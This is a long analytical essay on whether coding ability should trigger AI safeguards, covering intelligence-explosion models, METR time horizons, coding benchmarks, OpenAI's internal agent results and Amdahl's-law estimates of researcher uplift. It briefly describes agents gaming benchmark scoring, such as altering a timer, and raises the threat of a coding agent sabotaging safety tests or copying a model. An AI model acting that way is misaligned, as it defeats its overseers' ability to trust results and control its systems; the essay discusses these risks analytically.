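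Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies at once, probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025. The copies may think slowly at first. If the AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the copies work on finding better training methods, model designs and data, and each success lets the chips run more copies or more capable ones. Meanwhile, each new improvement takes more work to find as the easy ones run out. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of work each improvement requires.

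Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two copies need three months for the first and four copies need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first doubling takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one. In the simplified model these times add up to eight months, by which point progress would be infinite, though in reality physical limits would prevent this.

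The general condition depends on r, the number of times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, but a workforce twice as large does it, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. Progress therefore accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days with r at 3, or 41, 55 and 74 days with r at 0.7.

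Estimates of r from past progress vary widely. The central figure for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and the figure for computer chess is 0.8. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes, because earlier researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and the researchers in its model do not. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds estimates on both sides of 1, and warns that the measures of research effort and progress behind them are very imperfect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that earlier studies underestimated software progress, which makes acceleration more likely, but also ignored innovations that work only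 at larger scales of training, which makes it less likely.

The revised *AI 2027* model also estimates whether improvements in research taste alone could keep AI research accelerating. In the original forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling now takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so taste alone would not sustain the acceleration, although it does in 38% of simulations.

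The case where progress fades matters nearly as much for safety. Even with r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year, which Forethought compares very roughly to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined. This gain would come when models could already do all AI research, and rules that track only computing power would miss it. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a later Forethought analysis, put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

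The feedback loop Forethought describes starts only once AI can do all of the research, so it supports the premise that automated AI research is hazardous but not the premises about coding. A model that writes perfect programs but leaves the control out of an experiment still needs human researchers, and their number does not grow as the software improves.

### Would the gains stay narrow?

Faster AI research is dangerous only if it makes AI better at dangerous things. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI that is extremely good at AI research to need relatively little further improvement to excel at everything else, because many of the skills carry over. Reed (2026) disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that automated researchers confined to a data centre, with only test scores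 to guide them, would produce systems that excel at the tests but perform disappointingly in the real world.

Reed thinks that models become good at the tasks they can practise, and that programming is unusual because the internet holds an enormous record of the work itself. For most other jobs, it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model to manage a company from what people have written about management would be like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

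One response is that better algorithms could learn from much less data, but Reed answers that for many tasks no relevant data exists. Another is that AI could practise in simulations, but automated researchers could not tell whether success in a simulation counted as success in the world for a task they did not yet understand. Reed's example comes from programming itself, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accepted. For tasks that depend on what customers or voters want, the information becomes available only when those people respond to something real.

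The most serious reply is that AI would not need to know everything in advance if it could learn quickly on the job. Automated researchers might invent a much better way for models to keep learning after release. Reed doubts that they could tell which of two such methods was better without testing both on a varied set of real problems. Lifland, however, observes that the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and correcting one's own errors, help with a wide variety of tasks. AI research exercises those skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect superhuman coders to build richer training exercises quickly and cheaply, which would ease the slow work Reed describes of repairing models' failures one at a time.

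Nobody has settled how far such skills carry over. Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that a sealed data centre would produce an AI better than people at everything within a year. It is a much weaker reason to think automated AI research is safe, because AI companies are not sealed off. They sell their models and can learn from how people use them. Reed accepts that learning this way could lead to superintelligence, but expects it to be slow.

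More importantly, a system could be dangerous while excelling only at tasks with clear measures of success. These include many parts of AI research, as well as breaking into computers, where an attack either works or fails. A year of very fast progress in hacking could overwhelm defences that people take eighteen months to build, even if the AI remained poor at management and politics. Reed's argument is more reassuring about dangers that depend on new laboratory results, because those would still arrive only as fast as laboratories could produce them.

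The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Automated AI research would be a severe hazard because it could advance some dangerous abilities faster than the safeguards against them. It remains unproven that general superintelligence would follow within months, but a rule about coding does not depend on that stronger claim.

### The argument from breadth

Hacking is largely programming, which is a reason to watch coding ability regardless of its role in AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because models were improving so quickly at coding. OpenAI's concern in August 2026 about Astra's hacking ability fits that prediction.

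Coding skill also brings access to a company's systems, because a coding agent is only useful if it can read the company's code, change it and run programs on its machines. At an AI company, those machines may train the next model. As agents become better programmers, staff have reason to hand over more of the work and check less of it. An agent that tried to sabotage a safety test or copy a model would already have access to the company's systems. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, and so doubted that either met a security standard that requires protection against disgruntled employees as well as criminal gangs.

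Both dangers would remain even if faster coding did little for research, but neither is a strong reason to base a safeguard trigger on coding. A company can test hacking directly, and a model that codes well may be mediocre at hacking. Access depends on the permissions staff grant, so a mediocre coding model with broad access to the company's servers could do more harm than an excellent one confined to a single project. Rules about permissions and monitoring address that risk more directly than a coding score does.

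The breadth of coding ability is a better argument for making it an early-warning trigger or a testing priority. A jump in coding ability is a reason to reassess hacking, what agents can access inside the company, and automated research, so one fairly cheap test can prompt three more expensive ones.

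## What tests of coding and machine-learning engineering measure

An early-warning trigger needs a test that detects a rise in coding ability soon after it happens and gives similar results when repeated. Programming tests do fairly well on both counts. They show clearly that models are improving, and roughly how fast. They measure any one model's ability less precisely, and by late 2026 most had become too easy for the leading models. A high score is also weak evidence that a model can do research, because nearly all these tests set a well-defined problem and have a computer mark the answer.

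### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon puts models of very different ability on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the scale measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

METR starts with a set of tasks of widely varying length. The original set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In the critical essay *Against the METR graph*, Witkin counts 66 one-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, most of which take between a minute and five hours, and seven research engineering problems that take at least eight hours.

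METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, if three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking the task for faults.

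METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the predicted success rate is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length of task at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out at *h* ÷ 4^(1/*b*).

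GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures give a *b* of about 0.8, and the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be reliable at some of them and consistently fail at others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's time horizon does not show which tasks it can do reliably.

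The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, though it still allows one failure in five. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Recent models follow this pattern less closely. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour and ten minutes. Its 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with five or six times for GPT-5.

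*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest time horizon, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about a working week. That is close to the 40-hour level of concern in METR's report on GPT-5. The horizon of the best models has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

Figures this high are less certain than GPT-5's two hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Its November update added longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are largely estimates.

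### Disputes over the human times

Witkin argues that the data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. The HCAST times came from 140 people, recruited mainly through METR staff's professional contacts. The original study used 286 successful attempts at its 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. METR paid people between $50 and $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so most people might have earned more by working slowly.

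The contractors also lacked experience with the projects they worked on. When METR gave them problems from its own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin points out that if a specialist needs one hour for a job that takes a contractor five, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much engineering work the model can replace.

METR accepts much of this. It says its times are probably too long for professionals who know the project, and advises readers to think of a new employee or a freelancer. Its main defence in the original study was that the trend would still be important if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. Witkin replies that the errors may vary with the length of the task. If specialists save proportionally more time on long tasks than short ones, the true growth in horizons is slower than METR's chart shows.

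The error could also go in the opposite direction. Someone new to a codebase may spend most of a ten-minute task finding the right file, but on a month-long project they have weeks to use what they learned in the first few days. Unfamiliarity would then inflate the measured times of short tasks most, and the true growth would be faster than measured. To settle this, researchers would have to time specialists on long tasks, which is expensive.

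*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to test how uncertainty about human completion times affects the results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, because a task that defeats some people is harder than the times from successful attempts alone suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test how that would affect the trend.

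Witkin's verdict that the benchmark is almost uninformative is too harsh, because these results show that the trend is fairly reliable. The level is not, and it matters for a trigger because a company has to choose a number. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date on which a model crosses a given horizon by more than four months. A company that needs six months to strengthen its security could lose most of that time. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as specialists, the shift is 8 to 15 months. This error is in a safer direction, since the company would reach its trigger before models could match a specialist on tasks of that length.

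Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This does not undermine the recent growth in 50% horizons, which have been above 30 minutes for some time. However, 80% horizons such as GPT-5's 25 minutes are hard to interpret, because a small gain in ability could move a model's horizon across most of the range from two to 30 minutes.

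### Tidy tasks and messy ones

The tasks used to measure time horizons differ from ordinary work. A computer can score all of them. Few include penalties for a single mistake or require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. None involves other people or agents, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR listed these differences in its original study and scored the longer tasks for messiness. Witkin notes that no model available at the time succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of those longer tasks.

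METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. In a later study, it found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use. Another follow-up, on tasks outside software, found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons themselves were very different. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond programming, but an eight-hour horizon in coding is no reason to assume an eight-hour horizon in research.

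Models may also have seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, and Witkin estimates that almost two-thirds of those in METR's set carry some risk that the task or its solution was in the training data. Some agents also exploit the scoring instead of solving the problem. For instance, a model told to make a program faster might alter the timer. METR uses software to search its runs for such behaviour, and several people review the suspicious ones.

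A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes METR at least one to two weeks. That is fast enough to give early warning, even when horizons double every few months, if testers get the model when training ends rather than when it goes on sale. METR has had early access to some models. It recorded its conclusions about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before they were published.

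### Four benchmarks and what they leave out

Other benchmarks test narrower kinds of work. Academic researchers created SWE-bench in 2023, and Anthropic used it for its 2025 checkpoint. OpenAI built MLE-bench from data-science competitions and PaperBench from published machine-learning papers. METR's RE-Bench consists of the seven research engineering problems in the original time-horizon set. The early results in the table are now mainly of historical interest.

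| Benchmark | What the agent does | Early result | What the benchmark leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | Changes a project's code to fix a reported problem | The best model fixed about 2% | Deciding what to build, and whether maintainers would accept the code |
| MLE-bench (2024) | Trains models to compete in 75 past competitions | The best agent reached at least a bronze medal in 17% | Choosing the question, the data and the measure of success |
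| RE-Bench (2024) | Improves a score on open-ended engineering problems | The best agents beat experts given two hours, and lost to experts given longer | Choosing the goal, and working in a large company's codebase |
| PaperBench (2025) | Reproduces the results of 20 papers from scratch | The best agent earned 21% of the marks | Having the idea and designing the original experiments |

SWE-bench gives the agent a copy of a project and a description of a fault in it, so the agent does not have to notice that something is wrong. The repair is then checked with tests that failed before it and should now pass, and with others that should still pass. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people checked for faulty problems, was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August, according to a comment in tdo's thread. Models have since largely solved it. It can still show whether a small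 or cheap model can program, but it no longer separates the strongest models, and the remaining failures may be due as much to faulty tests as to weak models.

MLE-bench is closer to AI research, because the agent has to prepare data, train models and decide which approach to pursue next. Its competitions come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset, and human competitors' results set the standard for each medal. But the organisers have already chosen the question and the scoring. In the project on duplicate documents described earlier, an agent with these skills could train all three models well without realising that the third was necessary. Many winning solutions have also been online for years, so a high score today partly reflects memory.

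RE-Bench has the best human comparison of the four. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. A typical problem is to make a program run faster on a graphics chip without changing its output. The agents tried ideas far more quickly than the experts, and when each side had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high. The experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead at eight hours, and at 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

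That advantage has disappeared, or at least RE-Bench can no longer measure it. RE-Bench's problems were among the longest in the original set, and METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours means that the set has too few tasks hard enough to test the leading models.

PaperBench comes closest to testing a whole research project. The agent reads a paper, writes the code without seeing the authors' version, runs the experiments and tries to get the same results. An AI judge marks more than 8,000 separate requirements, which the papers' authors helped write. On a few papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored about 41% after 48 hours of work. Reproducing a paper tests a lot of machine-learning engineering and some experiment design, since papers leave out many details. It does not test research taste, because the authors have already found an idea that worked. OpenAI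 designed neither PaperBench nor MLE-bench for agents that can finish week-long tasks. The PaperBench papers also date from 2024, so later models may have learned from discussions of them and from the authors' code.

Any test with a fixed set of answers can saturate, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%. The same problem occurs at the top of the range. The paper proposes a statistical method that places many benchmarks on one scale, using models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, works this way. It can extend the scale as old tests saturate, but only while somebody keeps adding harder ones.

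Another remedy is to drop the pass mark. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run as fast as they could. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the program speed that the others reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Scores on this kind of test can keep rising as long as someone can make the program faster, and the result reflects how people use a model rather than what it does alone. But this was a pilot with a single engineering task, and the participants were given the goal of improving speed.

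### METR's November 2026 update

By mid-2026, METR could no longer determine how capable the best models were from its software tests alone. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR found no limit. It concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone.

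METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Weak coding would have been enough to rule out automated research two years earlier, but METR now had to rely on evidence other than weak coding.

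In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the measurements by adding software tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original set, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgement. They found that the exponential growth had continued on tasks that a computer can check.

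The models did less well on the tasks requiring judgement. In one, they had to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of METR's own research. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. This task tests whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one when there is no answer to look up, though it has little to do with machine learning.

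Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So coding ability and research judgement have risen together, and newer models probably tend to rank higher on both. But a coding score does not show how much a model's judgement has improved, because a model can complete a week of programming and still fail to design a test that a researcher would want to use.

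This is probably because a computer can check a program far more easily than a choice of research question, a reason Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for expecting AI to master coding first. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested several measures of ability for faster progress. The three that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics. WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets without outside tools, had not, although its data from before the newer "reasoning" models covered only about a year. If training mainly improves skills that are easy to check, coding scores will tend to rise faster than ability in the rest of research.

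That makes coding a better early warning but a worse measure of research ability. It also means the gap between coding and research ability could close suddenly if a company found a good way to train judgement.

Measurement is becoming harder partly because of cost. At the hourly rates METR paid for HCAST, having three people attempt a 40-hour task would cost between $6,000 and $12,000 in wages, before bonuses and the cost of attempts that people abandon. A hundred such tasks would cost around a million dollars and might be too easy for models within a year. Estimating how long people would take, instead of timing them, saves money but makes the time horizon less exact.

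Tasks that need judgement pose a different problem because a qualified person must read every answer, and qualified people may disagree. A computer can mark a thousand runs of a software test overnight, but METR's researchers could not assess a thousand proposed evaluations in that time. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the two-paper experiment described earlier, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

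METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic and a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but it was uncertain. The speedrun tests machine-learning engineering and is much harder to saturate than SWE-bench, but success on it did not settle whether the model could fully automate AI R&D.

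### Coding agents on real work at OpenAI

Companies also have evidence from the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The 46% counts only tasks that agents finished without human help.

Unlike a benchmark, this classification covers tasks from everyday work, so nobody has timed a person doing the same job, and there may be no automatic test of the result. Both the length of a task and its outcome therefore have to be estimated. Only unaided success counts, so an agent that does nine-tenths of a job before a researcher corrects one mistake has not succeeded, even though it has saved a lot of time. The success rate is best read as a measure of how far researchers can leave agents alone rather than how much the agents contribute.

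The same 46% implies that the agents' 50% time horizon on this work is around two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using the 80% time horizon. By Naam's figures, that horizon is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, while an extrapolation from METR's data gives almost 27 hours for the best models of September. Naam concludes that forecasts based on time horizons are badly misleading.

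Those numbers are not directly comparable. Naam's 27 hours is a projection from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not a measurement, and it describes the best models in the world, which OpenAI and Google staff were not necessarily using. When Naam matches the models, the gap falls from more than 130 times to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. As Naam's critics pointed out, some of the tasks may also have been impossible. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a fault that lies in the hardware, for example, the researcher will record a failure that no programmer could have avoided. But impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain a gap this large. Much of it probably arises because real work involves vague instructions and requires knowledge that nobody wrote down.

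Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the same weakness when Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is still rapid progress on the work that matters to an AI company. It may be an underestimate, because researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours removes part of this effect, but three hours of routine clean-up is easier than three hours of debugging a new training method. But researchers may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate without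 any change in the model.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. These claims can both be true, because a system that can do a three-day task may not do so reliably, and an intern is expected to need direction. A safety framework that used such a milestone as a trigger would have to specify a success rate as well as a task length.

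Success rates varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, a job that consists largely of watching and diagnosing, where they succeeded at 79% of tasks. They did worst at writing the code that serves models to users, where they succeeded at only 25%. Most people would regard this as straightforward programming, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes it as core software engineering.

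The difference between the monitoring and serving tasks has plausible explanations. An agent that monitors a run can compare the model's error rate with earlier runs, and it soon finds out whether a restart has worked. Serving code has to work with a large private codebase, run on many chips at once, never give one customer's answer to another, and respond quickly, so a correct change can still be too slow. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter on average, in which case part of the difference is due to length rather than skill.

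A single coding score depends heavily on which tasks go into it. OpenAI's agents would score 68% on a test that was four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving code, but 36% if those proportions were reversed. A company with a trigger at 50% could therefore set it off or avoid it by changing the mix of tasks, without any change in the model. Nor does a high score on SWE-bench guarantee ability in other kinds of programming, since models that have largely solved it still fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one important kind of engineering at OpenAI.

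A better trigger would therefore use separate scores for several kinds of engineering and give most weight to those that slow research down. For the duplicates project, a company might track whether agents can write the filter, adapt the training program and keep the runs going. High scores on all three would be much stronger evidence than a high average that engineering no longer limits research. The tasks could come from the company's own recent work, which would make them realistic and keep the answers out of the training data, but outsiders could not easily check the results.

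How often agents succeed without help is also a poor guide to how useful they are. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and some used as much as $23,000, Udinmwen reports. Yet agents working alone failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Using them that much can still make sense if a success saves three hours and a failure wastes ten minutes, or if a half-finished program is a good place to start.

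## How much faster coding speeds up researchers

How much coding agents increase a researcher's output depends on how much of the job is coding and what the researcher does with the time saved. A safeguard trigger based on coding ability relies on this increase being large. Assuming researchers have all the computing power they need, the evidence suggests that coding agents had made each of them roughly twice as productive by mid-2026, a much smaller gain than in coding itself.

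### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and the other half reading, planning, discussing results and writing. A tool that makes coding four times as fast cuts coding time from 20 hours to five. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the researcher finishes in 25 hours and is 1.6 times as fast overall.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. Let *f* be the share of working time that coding took before AI, and let *s* be the coding uplift, so that *s* is 10 if coding is ten times as fast. A job that used to take one unit of time consisted of *f* units of coding and 1 − *f* units of everything else. The coding now takes *f*/*s*, so the whole job takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

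speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As coding gets faster, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, even a tool that wrote perfect code instantly would only double their output.

| Coding's share of time before AI | Speed-up if coding is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
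| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

The early gains in coding speed matter most. For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, a tenfold coding speedup raises output by 82%. Doubling the speedup to twentyfold adds only another 5%, because by then coding already takes up less than a tenth of the week.

The share of time spent coding matters at least as much as the uplift, and it is poorly known. It depends on what counts as coding. In the project on duplicate documents, an engineer might spend a third of the hours writing the filter and changing the training program, and about 40% watching runs and fixing failures. The limit is 1.5 if only the first third counts as coding, and almost 4 if all of this work does.

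### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) used the law to criticise the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI eventually speeds up research 2,000 times. A speed-up that large requires AI to accelerate almost everything. If people still had to do 0.05% of the original work at the old pace, a little over a minute in a 40-hour week, research could speed up at most 2,000 times, even if AI did the rest instantly.

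Newman thought the forecast oversimplified AI research as choosing, running and interpreting experiments. Companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, run safety tests and try out new models informally. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and in Newman's view Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as twofold.

The forecast already included a reply to this objection, based on an imagined AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but can't help run them. Running them takes half of researchers' time. If the AI chose experiments that were three times as informative, progress would triple even though nobody worked any faster. That is more than the twofold gain that Amdahl's law seems to allow, because the law applies to the time a fixed piece of work takes, and better choices change which work people do.

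Newman gave two answers. First, progress is not simply the product of two factors, because research has many parts and strength in one cannot always make up for weakness in another. Second, AI will probably be able to carry out experiments well before it can choose better ones, which is the skill in the example. The second answer matters more for a coding trigger, because an AI that is strong at coding and weak at choosing experiments is the reverse of the one in the example.

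In the comments, a co-author replied that their analysis "stands firm" because it already allowed for these bottlenecks, though they were very uncertain about the numbers. Much of the disagreement was about definitions. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, a system must be able to do all of the best researcher's job, including any task that would otherwise be a bottleneck. Newman agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on misunderstanding these milestones. How long it would take to build such a system remains in dispute.

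That settles little about the first milestone, the superhuman coder, because its definition covers only coding tasks. Amdahl's law applies here, as Kokotajlo and Lifland accept. If coding had taken half the time, even the hundredfold gain in coding speed that they assume would speed up the work overall by a factor of just under 2. For time savings alone to give their figure of 5, coding would have to have taken about 81% of the time. They instead reach 5 mostly by supposing that fast coding lets a company use its chips better.

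Their reasoning also points to a limit of the law. The 40-hour example assumed that the researcher does the same work as before, only faster. But when a task takes less time, people usually do more of it. A researcher who can write a program in ten minutes may check three definitions of "near-duplicate" instead of one, add a control they previously had no time for, and chart the results to inspect them. This extra work doesn't save time, but some of it improves the research.

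### Eight times as much code

The best-known figure on faster coding comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of that year, the company's engineers were each adding about eight times as much code a day to its codebase as they had before coding agents. The essay gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The difference is probably loose wording, since output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged.

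Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that eight times almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to try to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. Kwa presents the result as a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with.

Kwa treats research as a product with two inputs, code and everything else, and uses a production function, the economist's formula for how much value a given mix of inputs yields. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, output is

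(code)^*f* × (other work)^(1 − *f*)

If code output rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, researcher uplift is *M*^*f*. With *M* = 8 and *f* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This is more than the limit of 2 from Amdahl's law because researchers in the Cobb-Douglas model still spend half their time coding and write eight times as much code, instead of just finishing the same work sooner. The extra code is worth less per line than the original code, so eight times the code gives less than three times the research.

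Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. If coding instead took 30% of researchers' time before AI, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and if it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3. Uplift exceeds 2 only if the share was more than a third.

### What if code cannot replace other work?

The Cobb-Douglas formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the two inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Cobb-Douglas sets σ to 1. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a researcher short of time to think could compensate by writing code, for instance to test every option instead of reasoning about which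 is best.

The general formula measures both inputs relative to their levels before AI. Let *c* be the new amount of code and *o* the new amount of other work. Output is then

(*f*·*c*^ρ + (1 − *f*)·*o*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A researcher who wants to get the most done divides the week so that another hour of coding is worth exactly as much as another hour of anything else. This happens when *c*/*o* = *s*^σ. If σ is 0, faster coding does not change the mix of code and other work at all, and the larger σ is, the further the mix shifts towards code. The week has a fixed length, so it is also true that *f*·*c*/*s* + (1 − *f*)·*o* = 1. Solving the two equations gives researcher uplift *U* and code output *M*, which is the same thing as *c*:

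*U* = [*f*·*s*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *f*]^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *s*^σ · *U*^(1 − σ)

With σ = 0, the formula for *U* turns into Amdahl's law. (At σ = 1 the exponent is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches the Cobb-Douglas answer.)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows *s* or σ, but the company has published *M*. Kwa therefore set *f* to 0.5 and calculated, for each value of σ, how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift.

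| σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | | |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
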